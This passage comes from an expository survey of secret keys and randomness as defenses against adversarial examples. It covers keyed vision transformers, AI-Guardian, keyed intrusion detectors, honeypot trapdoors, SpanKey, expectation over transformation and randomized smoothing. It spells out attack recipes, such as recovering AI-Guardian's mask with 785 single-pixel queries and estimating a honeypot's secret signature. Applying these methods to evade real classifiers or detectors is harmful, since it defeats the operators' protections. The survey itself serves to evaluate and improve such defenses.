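because Pᵀ undoes P. This is exactly what the original network computes. For every key, then, there are weights that make the keyed system give the same answer as an unkeyed one on every possible image. Training need not arrive at exactly these weights, but they are accurate, and Iijima and colleagues themselves credit the patch structure for the high accuracy of keyed transformers. From the outside, such a system has no trace of a key. It is a real case of the system imagined in the first section, which draws a key and then ignores it.

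This also limits how much changing the key can help. MaungMaung and colleagues replaced keys with much less computation by fine-tuning a public transformer on shuffled images instead of training a new model for each key. In one version, they trained only small matrices added to the existing weights. Their best ImageNet model correctly classified 83.40% of ordinary images, about 1.7 percentage points less than without a key. Easier replacement is real progress, but changing the key does not hinder an attacker who relies on queries and never used the old key.

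Because keyed models fail under Square Attack, Iijima and colleagues trained four models with different keys. For each query, their system averages the scores of three or four of these models, chosen at random. The last two rows of the table separate the effect of using several keys from that of the random choice. Going from one key to four raised accuracy under Square Attack from 0.43% to 1.54%. Choosing at random which models to average raised it to 76.50%. With five models, accuracy was 80.08%.

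Iijima and colleagues conclude that their ensemble, with 76.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, does better than the best RobustBench model, with 71.07%. But the RobustBench model faces an attacker who knows everything about it. When they gave the gradient attacker two of the ensemble's four keys, accuracy fell to 27.86%, and with all four it fell to 0.26%. They did not test a bypass attack, although an attacker with the weights could put a trainable matrix in front of each of the four models, as Rusu and colleagues did with a single model.

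The random choice also gives each query one of only five possible systems, since there are four ways to pick three models out of four and one way to pick all four. Because the scores depend partly on which models answered, an attacker using Square Attack keeps some useless changes and throws away some good ones. An attacker who knows about the random choice can send each image several times and average the scores. Standard AutoAttack doesn't do this, and Iijima and colleagues don't describe adding it, so the 76.29% may mostly measure how well the random choice confuses an attacker who does not allow for it.

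## Can an attacker recover the secret by querying the classifier?

An attacker can use Square Attack to fool a keyed classifier without learning anything about the key, but has to start again with every new image. An attacker who recovers the key has to do so only once, and can then run PGD on any number of images as if the defender had published the whole system. Carlini and colleagues had this attacker in mind when they asked that a legitimate secret be nonextractable.

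### The three secrets of AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, which Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, uses a backdoor as a defense. A backdoor is a pattern that makes a model give a particular answer because someone trained the model to react to it. The defender draws three secrets:

- a mask M, with an entry for every pixel that is 1 if the system keeps the pixel and 0 if it overwrites it
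- a pattern Z, which supplies the values for the overwritten pixels
- a permutation P, which exchanges the class labels among themselves.

Together, the mask and the pattern define a transformation:

t(x) = M·x + (1 − M)·Z

The defender trains a single network f to do two things. For an ordinary image x with label y, f should answer y. For the same image with the pattern in place, it should answer P(y). The deployed system adds the pattern to every image and translates the answer back:

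g(x) = P⁻¹( f(t(x)) )

If P turns 3 into 7, for example, the network outputs 7 for a handwritten 3 with the pattern, and the system reports a 3. The defense also included a round of adversarial training.

The attacker knows f and its weights and can query g, which returns a score for each class, but doesn't know M, Z or P. The designers hope that changes computed on f alone will not fool g. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) quotes them as writing that only the server stores the trigger, so "attackers need to hack the server to obtain it".

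### How Carlini recovered them

Carlini recovered all three secrets through queries alone, starting with the mask. If the system overwrites a pixel, changing that pixel in the query can't affect the scores. For example, if an image has four pixels and the system overwrites the third with 0.8, an all-black image (0, 0, 0, 0) reaches the network as (0, 0, 0.8, 0). If the attacker makes the third pixel white, the network receives the same input and returns exactly the same scores. If the attacker makes the first pixel white instead, the network receives (1, 0, 0.8, 0) and the scores change. For MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the attacker submits one black image and 784 images with a single white pixel each, or 785 queries in total.

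An attacker can recover the permutation P from f alone, without any queries. f was trained to label a 3 with the secret pattern as a "7", so a single change that turns almost any 3 into a "7" already exists. Changes that turn every 3 into a "5" or an "8" are harder to find. For each pair of classes, Carlini ran ten steps of PGD to search for one change that would work on all images of the first class. He then took the easiest target for each class as its partner under P. This requires examining only 90 pairs, rather than all 10! (about 3.6 million) permutations of the ten labels.

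That leaves the pattern. Knowing M and P, the attacker can simulate the whole system at home with a guessed pattern Z' and adjust the guess by gradient descent until the simulation gives the recorded answers. This means minimizing the average over the queried images of

‖ g(x) − P⁻¹( f(M·x + (1 − M)·Z') ) ‖.

Each query returns ten scores and the pattern has at most 784 unknown values, so about 78 queries are enough to recover it. The queries can use any images, so the attacker can reuse the scores from the search for the mask.

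Carlini tested each step of the attack on 100 models that he had trained with different random secrets. He recovered the mask and the permutation perfectly every time, and the pattern exactly after rounding to whole pixel values. The complete attack could change inputs by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit in the original paper. It produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time on each of 100 models and reduced their accuracy to 0%.

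The evaluation section of Carlini's paper reports a 92% success rate for chosen labels and an accuracy of 0% on the official models that AI-Guardian's designers had released. The introduction says that the attack reduced robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is probably the share of images that did not get the chosen label, though they may still have got a wrong one. AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack fools their defense.

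The original evaluation missed all this because, according to Carlini, it included no attempt to extract the secret with queries and no argument that doing so would be hard. Other results in it should have raised suspicion. It reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with changes of up to 2.0, which is twice the full range from black to white and enough to replace any picture with any other.

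The key in AI-Guardian is also hard to replace. AI-Guardian's designers never defined the set of possible keys and suggested only that users "try different patterns", so there is no fixed procedure for drawing a new one. A new key also requires retraining, because f has to learn it.

Programming the attack did not take unusual skill. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote all the code from Carlini's instructions, although he is sure he would have been faster without it. He first tried to recover the pattern before the permutation, which failed. An early working version used no gradients and needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Using gradients from a local copy of f eliminated almost all of those queries.

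### Keys in intrusion detectors

Designers of network intrusion detectors tried secret keys years before anyone used them to scramble images. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet of data looks unusual. An attacker who knows how the detector works can attempt a mimicry attack, which disguises a harmful packet as a normal one.

Anagram, a detector from 2006, breaks each packet into short runs of bytes and calculates what share of them did not appear in its training data. If 30 of a packet's 100 runs are new, the score is 0.3. An attacker can lower it to 0.03 by adding 900 runs that did appear in the training data. Anagram's designers suggested using a secret mask to determine how the detector processes each packet, so that such padding would be harder to plan.

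Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, found that an attacker who can send packets of their own choosing for a short time can recover this mask. The paper proposes a simple countermeasure to this attack. It also found that an attacker who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if the detector had no mask. In the game for keyed classifiers, this means W* is higher than the attacker's success rate against the same system without a secret. A defender who adds such a mask is therefore relying on it to stay secret.

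KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System) applied Kerckhoffs's principle more deliberately. The paper that introduced it, *KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010), cites Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder. KIDS splits the contents of a packet into words wherever it finds a delimiter, and learns which words and sequences of words are normal. The secret key is the set of delimiters. If the delimiters are "=" and "&", the text "user=anna&id=7" contains the words "user", "anna", "id" and "7". If they are "e" and "n", the same text splits into "us", "r=a" and "a&id=7". An attacker who doesn't know the delimiters doesn't know which words to imitate. Any subset of the 256 possible byte values can serve as the delimiters, so there are up to 2^256 keys.

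Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, showed that an attacker can recover the key with a small number of queries, as long as the detector gives some feedback on them. They presented attacks for two settings and concluded that KIDS lacks the security its designers claimed.

A simplified attack shows why so few queries can be enough. Suppose the attacker knows two strings that the detector accepts as normal words, say "user" and "anna", and wants to know whether "=" is a delimiter. The attacker sends a packet that repeats "user=anna" many times. If "=" is a delimiter, the detector splits the packet into familiar words and returns a low score. Otherwise, it treats the packet as one long unfamiliar word and returns a high score. Repeating the test for every byte value takes at most 256 packets, one for each bit of the key.

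### Why the attacker can take the key apart

A padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Similarly, when a system's output depends on each part of the secret separately, an attacker can check one part at a time. If three parts have K_1, K_2 and K_3 possible values, this takes at most K_1 + K_2 + K_3 tries, compared with up to K_1 × K_2 × K_3 if the attacker has to guess all three at once.

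AI-Guardian's mask has 2^784 possible values, but an attacker can test each entry separately with a single white pixel. KIDS's delimiters are just as independent in the simplified attack. The key search on shuffled images in the previous section exploited a weaker form of the same flaw, since accuracy rose a little with each correct swap. An attacker can recover a secret piece by piece even when the pieces are not completely independent. Carlini needed AI-Guardian's permutation to find its pattern, but he could find the permutation without the pattern, so the work for the two steps still added up instead of multiplying.

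Watermark detectors have a similar problem. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in a picture or recording, often to prove who owns it. In a simple scheme, the detector multiplies each pixel value x_i by the corresponding value w_i of the secret pattern and adds the products:

c = Σ_i w_i · x_i

The detector reports a watermark if c exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier. An attacker can recover its weights w_i with about one query per pixel if the detector returns c, or about ten queries per pixel if it returns only yes or no.

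Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) point out in *Fraternal Twins* that researchers on watermarking and on adversarial machine learning had developed much the same attacks and defenses without noticing each other's work. Evading a classifier corresponds to removing a watermark, and extracting a model corresponds to estimating the watermark's pattern. In watermarking, as in machine learning, the second attack is more damaging. An attacker who has the pattern can remove the watermark perfectly and also forge it onto other pictures.

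Cipher designers avoid this problem by mixing every part of the key into every part of the output. This is hard to do in a classifier, which should give similar outputs for similar images. In AI-Guardian, each pixel of the query affects at most one pixel of the network's input, and anyone can observe whether it has an effect.

### Trapdoors that attract the attacker

The secret in the honeypot defense cannot stay completely hidden, because the defense depends on attackers finding it. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) plant weaknesses called trapdoors in a model. For example, the defender may train the model to give a certain label whenever a faint square of 6 × 6 pixels appears in one corner of the image. An attacker who uses gradients to search for changes that produce that label should find the trapdoor before any natural weakness.

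The resulting adversarial image need not contain the square, but it produces similar activity inside the network. Let h(x) be the outputs of the neurons in one of the network's last layers. The defender averages h over many images that contain the trapdoor and keeps the result, the signature S, secret. The detector rejects an image if

h(x)·S / (‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖) > τ.

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

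Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights but not the detector. They say the defender can reset both the trapdoor and the detector after a leak. This requires retraining the model, and training took up to 50% longer with a trapdoor for every label than without trapdoors. Across four image benchmarks, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from six standard attacks while rejecting 5% of normal images.

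Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version in two and a half hours. He first gave the attacker the signature S. While an image was still classified correctly, his attack pushed it toward an error, but only in directions that did not increase its similarity to S. Once the image fooled the classifier, the attack used the remaining steps to reduce that similarity.

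The usual measure for a detector is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and Carlini reduced it to 0.02. At a threshold that rejects 10% of normal images, the detector caught none of Carlini's adversarial images.

He then showed that the attacker can do without the signature. The defense works only if ordinary attacks produce images that resemble the trapdoor. So the attacker runs an ordinary attack A on many images and averages the activity that results:

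S' = average over x of h(A(x))

The attacker then uses S' in place of S. The more reliably a trapdoor attracts attacks, the better this estimate should be. The attacker needs the weights, which the threat model assumes they have, but does not have to query the detector.

Carlini had approached Shan and colleagues before the final version of their paper, and they added both attacks to it, concluding that the attacks "effectively break" the basic defense. They also tried two remedies: planting several trapdoors per label and comparing only a random 5% of the neurons. On MNIST, the attack with the known signature had succeeded nearly 90% of the time, and sampling the neurons lowered this to about 40%. The two remedies together reduced the success rate of the attack that estimates the signature to below 40%.

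Each of these figures comes from 50 attacks, so chance alone could shift a rate of 40% by ten points or more. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary. In his 2020 paper, Carlini did not test the remedies. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later attacked a CIFAR-10 version that ignores the same random sample of neurons for every image (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, 2021). Shan and colleagues confirmed that the resulting images evaded their detector. They had also suggested drawing a new sample for every image, which would be a different defense because the attacker could not plan for one particular sample.

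### SpanKey and the effective size of a key

An attacker who estimates the signature only approximately can still succeed, so the number of possible secrets says little about how hard it is to find a useful one. A better measure is the effective key size in bits:

−log₂( share of possible keys that work )

However long the key is, its effective size is about 20 bits if one key in a million works, and zero if every key works.

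SpanKey, by Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, provides an extreme example. It is a scheme for access control, not for robustness against adversarial examples: people with a valid key should get useful answers from a model, and everybody else should get none. The defender draws a secret matrix B with m rows. For each use of the model, the system draws m random numbers α_1, …, α_m, forms the key

k = α_1·b_1 + … + α_m·b_m

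from the rows b_i of B, and uses k to modify the values inside the network. Training teaches the network to classify normally with such keys and to choose an extra "reject" class with others.

In a test on MNIST with m = 8, the eight random numbers total 256 bits if each is stored in 32 bits. Yan assumed that the attacker knows B and has to find the numbers. A single random choice gave 99.2% accuracy, while the best of 300 random choices and 300 steps of gradient descent each gave 99.3%. Searching barely helped because training had taught the network to accept every combination of B's rows. With B known, the effective size of the key is therefore about zero bits. A random key that was not such a combination gave 0% accuracy, so the protection comes entirely from B.

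An attacker does not need to know B, because any valid key works. An attacker who obtained a single key k from a careless user could keep using it. Changing B would stop this, but the network would have to learn the new matrix.

Yan also tested an attacker who had the model's weights but didn't know B. The attacker removed the "reject" class and continued training on 50 labelled images. After ten passes through them, the model was right 97.9% of the time without a key, compared with 64.8% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. Yan makes no cryptographic claims for SpanKey and says it can't withstand an attacker who has both the leaked weights and a little labelled data.

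### Would label-only answers or query limits have helped?

Several of these attacks recover the secret from the model's weights without querying the protected system. This is how Carlini found AI-Guardian's permutation and the honeypot's signature, and how Yan removed SpanKey's lock. In each case the defender had trained the model together with the secret, which left traces in the weights. Restricting the system's answers does not stop such attacks, so the defender would have to hide the weights as well.

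Hiding the weights may not be enough to protect the honeypot either. Shan and colleagues tested an attacker who trains a surrogate on the model's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. The surrogate learned the trapdoors from those answers, so the detector caught over 95% of the adversarial images computed on it. Shan and colleagues count this as a success for the defense, but an attacker who suspected that the surrogate contained trapdoors could look for them and try to avoid them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

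An attacker would have needed more queries to recover AI-Guardian's mask if the classifier had returned only labels. One white pixel seldom changes the label of a black image, so Carlini's 785 queries would reveal very little. The attacker could instead borrow the method that Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini used to identify preprocessors, and find two almost identical images on opposite sides of a decision boundary in about 40 queries. Changing the same pixel in both should flip one of the labels unless the system overwrites that pixel. At two queries per pixel, the whole mask would take about 1,600 queries. This estimate is optimistic, since some pixels may have too little influence to flip either label.

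An attacker who knew M and P could look for the pattern without the system's scores, by searching for a Z' that makes f output P(y) on the attacker's own labelled images, much as Rusu and colleagues trained a substitute for a secret transformation. Carlini mentions that he also found an attack on AI-Guardian that used no queries and worked well, though not as well as the published one. Returning only labels would therefore probably have slowed the attack without stopping it.

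They would do little for the intrusion detectors. In the simplified attack on KIDS, the attacker could first add unfamiliar words to a packet until it was just short of raising an alarm. One more unfamiliar word would then set off the alarm, and the attacker could get the answer from that alone. Hiding the alarms from outsiders would prevent this, but a system that blocks suspicious packets reveals its decision every time.

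A defender can also watch for suspicious queries. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes defenses that compare incoming queries with one another to catch an attack in progress. Carlini's 784 nearly black images would be easy to spot, but the search for the pattern would be much harder to spot because it works with any images, including ordinary digits. Quiring and colleagues showed that a defense of this kind, borrowed from watermarking, can hinder the extraction of decision trees, simple models that classify by a series of yes-or-no questions.

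Query limits are less effective against key recovery than against Square Attack. A limit of 100 queries per image would make Square Attack much weaker, but recovering a key isn't tied to any particular image, so the attacker can spread the queries over days or over several accounts. At 100 queries a day per account, 785 queries take eight days with one account and less than a day with ten. A daily limit protects the key only if the defender replaces it before the attacker can finish, which for AI-Guardian would mean retraining the model every few days or even hours.

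## Does drawing fresh randomness for every input help?

Random values that a system draws anew for each query pass both tests for a legitimate secret, but the attacker still knows their distribution. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and the defense but not which values the system will draw. Under this threat model, the randomness protects an image only if no small change to the image fools the classifier under most draws.

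### Attacking the average

Let r be the random values, p their published distribution and t_r the transformation they select, so that the system returns f(t_r(x)). If an attacker runs PGD with one particular r, the result may fail because the system draws a different one. The attacker therefore looks for an x' within the permitted distance that makes the average loss over all draws as large as possible:

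J(x') = E_{r∼p}[ L(f(t_r(x')), y) ]

The distribution p doesn't depend on x', so the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it at home from m draws r_1, …, r_m:

∇J(x') ≈ (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(f(t_{r_j}(x')), y)

A PGD step then becomes

x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + α · sign( (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(f(t_{r_j}(x_i)), y) ) ),

with new draws at every step. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT.

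Suppose that for one pixel the gradient averages 0.2 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 1 and a roughly normal distribution. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 30 draws raises this to 86%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. If the defender doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many draws for the same reliability. But more noise also makes the classifier less accurate, whereas a cipher designer can double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, with almost no downside. Athalye and colleagues add that a defense isn't more robust merely because computing an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

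### The record of randomized preprocessing

Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by enlarging each 299 × 299 image to a random size, up to 330 pixels a side, and placing it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. This allows 12,528 patterns, or less than 14 bits of randomness. Their strongest attack optimized the image against a small, fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8% on images the classifier originally got right. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible.

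Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from a new random sample at each step, so they didn't have to go through all the patterns. Their attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Guo and colleagues defended against attacks by deleting random pixels and filling in the gaps, or by rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. They thought the attacker's ignorance of the random values was "particularly crucial", and their best defenses kept accuracy above 60%. Expectation over transformation (EOT), combined with approximate derivatives for transformations that weren't differentiable, reduced accuracy to 0%.

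Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, puts the randomness inside the network by setting random neurons in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on how active they are, and scaling up the rest. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with changes of up to 0.015 and to 0% with changes of up to 0.031.

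Even the averaging was mostly unnecessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks on five broken defenses with only one draw per step, and succeeded at least 96.1% of the time against each. For random resizing and padding, they needed 200 gradients per image, while the attack with EOT had used 30,000. One draw per step can be enough because the randomness averages out over many small steps. In the example above, 58% of the steps move the pixel the right way and 42% the wrong way, so after 200 steps it has moved about 32 steps in the right direction. EOT did help against larger noise. Against strong Gaussian noise, an attack using 1,000 gradients produced a chosen wrong label 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

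Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried using more randomness with BaRT, which they presented in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. BaRT applies a random selection from 25 transformations to each image, in random order and with random settings. The transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, noise and colour changes. An attacker would have to find one change to the image that still works under a huge number of combinations. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work on ImageNet.

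In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) examined this claim, which they summarize in their conference slides as a rise from 1.5% to 36%. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255. Raff and colleagues had used EOT, but they computed most gradients through small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. These networks imitated some transformations badly. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the networks could not learn a crop that moves pixels farther than that. The attack left BaRT 52.32% accurate when it used these networks, and 25.24% accurate when it used exact derivatives wherever they exist. Even ignoring the transformations when computing gradients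 made the attack stronger than using the networks did, leaving BaRT 36.49% accurate.

BaRT might have failed because its settings were poor, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defense of this type. They used 33 differentiable transformations and let an automatic search choose their strengths and probabilities. Ordinary EOT reduced this defense's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.04% to 70.79%, and their attack reduced it to 6.34%. To make its steps less noisy, their attack averages the network's scores over the draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With momentum alone, the attack left 23% accuracy, and with only the other two changes it left 51%.

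| Defense | Data | Accuracy under the weaker attack (%) | Accuracy under the stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.32 | 25.24 |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.79 | 6.34 |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.83 | 29.91 |

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the tuned defense kept some accuracy under attack, while an undefended model fell to 0%. But an adversarially trained model without randomness kept 46.89% accuracy under attack and was about as accurate as the tuned defense on ordinary images. Adding adversarial training to the random transformations raised their accuracy under attack to 41.30%, still lower than adversarial training alone.

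AutoAttack did much worse than either attack on the tuned Imagenette defense, which stayed 85.46% accurate even when AutoAttack was combined with EOT. AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the classifier's first mistake, which may be due to chance when the classifier is randomized. This is another reason to doubt the AutoAttack result that Iijima and colleagues reported for their randomly chosen keyed transformers.

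Before BaRT, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) had already found that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomized preprocessing defenses it compared, although more randomness made the attacker work harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defense unless it is used in a principled way.

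### Why training for the randomness weakens it

A random transformation usually makes a classifier less accurate, so the defender trains it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues point out that this training works against the defense. A classifier is perfectly invariant to the randomness if

F(t_r(x)) = F(x) for every r and every x.

It then gives the same outputs as the undefended classifier, including the wrong outputs for adversarial examples. Its secret is legitimate but has no effect, as in the keyed system that doesn't use its key.

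Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and around −1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses the sign of x. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², and the attacker may then shift x by up to ε. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to make up for the added mean, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining variation. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give:

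| Classifier | Correct without attack (%) | Still correct under attack, of those (%) | Correct under attack, of all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift added | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

The third column is the theorem's measure of robustness. By that measure, the random shift helps at first, but the benefit shrinks with retraining and disappears with the vote. The last column covers all inputs, and there the undefended classifier gets more right under attack than either version that relies on a single random draw. The shift looks protective only because the third column leaves out the many inputs that the shift causes the classifier to get wrong before the attack begins. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that such defenses appear robust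 because of the errors they introduce.

Their experiments on Imagenette, which used up to six of BaRT's transformations at a time, follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images restored its ordinary accuracy to above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, an attacker could almost never produce a chosen wrong label before fine-tuning, but succeeded far more often afterwards.

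They leave open whether randomness could help in cases their theorem does not cover, and suggest looking for tasks that divide into independent parts, such as recognizing a spoken word from different frequency bands. If the classifier chose a part at random, an attacker would have to fool every part, while the classifier could be accurate on each.

### Submitting the same image again

EOT seeks an image that works on most draws, but an attacker may need only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent try, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. An image that fools it on only one try in ten therefore succeeds within twenty tries with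 probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

To hold that figure to 10%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate of each try to about 0.5%.

If the defender draws r once and keeps it, the classifier is deterministic and always gives the same answer for the same image. The image then has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier on the first try, and if it fails, submitting it again won't help.

Readers cannot detect this weakness from robust accuracy as papers usually report it. If accuracy is 90% because the attack always works on a tenth of the images and never on the rest, repeating it gains nothing. If the attack instead works a tenth of the time on every image, twenty tries bring accuracy down to 12%. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten runs. They note that counting an attack as successful if any of several tries causes an error might be more realistic in some settings,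 but they don't study attackers who get several tries.

Attackers can retry wherever a query takes little effort and carries little risk, and Lucas and colleagues expect them to do so when a success is also valuable. A spammer who sends the same message to a thousand addresses gets a thousand tries if the filter draws new values for each copy. While retrying, the attacker only needs to be able to tell when an attempt has worked, and doesn't need scores or gradients. The argument is much weaker if each failure locks an account or alerts a guard.

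Voting over several draws helps. If each draw is wrong with probability 0.1, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.028, and the attacker's chance of succeeding within twenty tries falls from 88% to 43%. With enough draws, the system becomes nearly deterministic. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must attack this averaged classifier and count an attack as successful only after enough draws to be sure that the average is wrong. This standard is right for a system that averages many draws for every answer, but it overstates the robustness of one that returns the result of a single draw.

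Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three well-known randomized defenses depend on their randomness. They made each one deterministic by using the same random values for every image, then ran PGD on both versions. Randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, was equally robust in both versions once the vote included about five copies. Another defense adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, a network that rates how natural an image looks. It behaved almost identically with fixed noise.

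The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating diffusion model. It was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. That 21-point loss is large, although Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survives. Alternating between two patterns restored accuracy to 83%, and cycling through three restored it fully. Much of the gain probably came from an attack that worked poorly against changing noise, since an attacker could easily average over three known patterns.

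They recommend that designers avoid randomness where possible, both in use and in testing, and that those who do use it also evaluate a deterministic version. An evaluator can then check PGD by taking a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and trying every point on a grid. With two dimensions and 51 values in each, that is at most 2,601 points. If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the defense is making adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient. On a deterministic defense known to do this, one run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%.

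If a defender fixes the noise by computing it from the image, an attacker can change one pixel to get a new draw, which restores the attacker's twenty chances. Using the same noise for every image prevents this, but that noise stays in use for a long time and may leak. The deterministic version is therefore safe to deploy only if it remains robust when the attacker knows the noise, as Lucas and colleagues assumed in their tests of smoothing.

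### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, in the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, uses randomness for a different purpose. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the underlying classifier returns class A on a share p_A > 1/2 of all noisy copies, the most common answer remains A for every x' with

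‖x' − x‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where the left side is the L2 size of the change and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface. If noise pushes the image across that surface with probability 1 − p_A, the image must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from it, and any shorter move leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the right side.

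With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified distance is about 1.16. That is more than twice the average change made by the attack on MagNet for CIFAR-10, but less than the 1.74 that an attacker can reach by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. Certifying a distance of 1.74 with the same σ would require a p_A of about 0.9998.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights, σ and the whole procedure and has unlimited computing power, because it covers every x' within the distance, not only those that some attack can find. In the game for keyed classifiers, this guarantee doesn't depend on anything the defender could hide.

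A real system can only estimate the vote, typically from 100 noisy copies, so the guarantee depends on those copies being a fair sample. If the system reuses noise that the attacker knows, the attacker can search for an image on which the copies are unrepresentative, and Lucas and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer applies. The attacker therefore must not be able to predict the noise before the system answers, but the defender could publish it afterward.

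Sampling also lets an attacker submit the same input repeatedly until a random draw produces an error. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and calculated how often repeated votes would all be correct. Even with 100 copies per vote, accuracy fell below that of the deterministic version as the number of tries grew. The images at risk are those with close votes, and the system can decline to classify them.

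### Can a randomized classifier be better in theory?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defense as a zero-sum game. They show that the game has no Nash equilibrium if both sides must play deterministically, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier performs better. Their randomized classifier was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

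By contrast, Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues concluded in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that, with two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. To see why, let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier calls x a dog and not a cat. Each threshold a between 0 and 1 then defines a deterministic classifier that answers "dog" exactly when h(x) > a.

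The best attack on a picture of a dog is the permitted x' with the lowest h, whatever the threshold. If that lowest h is 0.7, the attack fools the randomized classifier with probability 0.3. It also fools 30% of the deterministic classifiers, those with thresholds of 0.7 and above. The same reasoning holds for cats, with the highest h in place of the lowest. The randomized classifier's accuracy under attack therefore equals the average accuracy under attack of the deterministic classifiers, so at least one deterministic classifier does at least as well as the randomized one.

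Suppose a system for telling cats from dogs rotates each picture slightly left or right, with equal probability, before classifying it. For every picture, an attacker can fool the classifier after a left rotation or after a right rotation, but no single change works for both. A system that always rotates in the same direction is 0% accurate under attack, while one that chooses at random is 50% accurate. But a deterministic system can apply both rotations and answer "dog" if either result looks like a dog. Under attack, it gets every dog right and every cat wrong, so it is also 50% accurate if the two are equally common, and more accurate if dogs outnumber cats.

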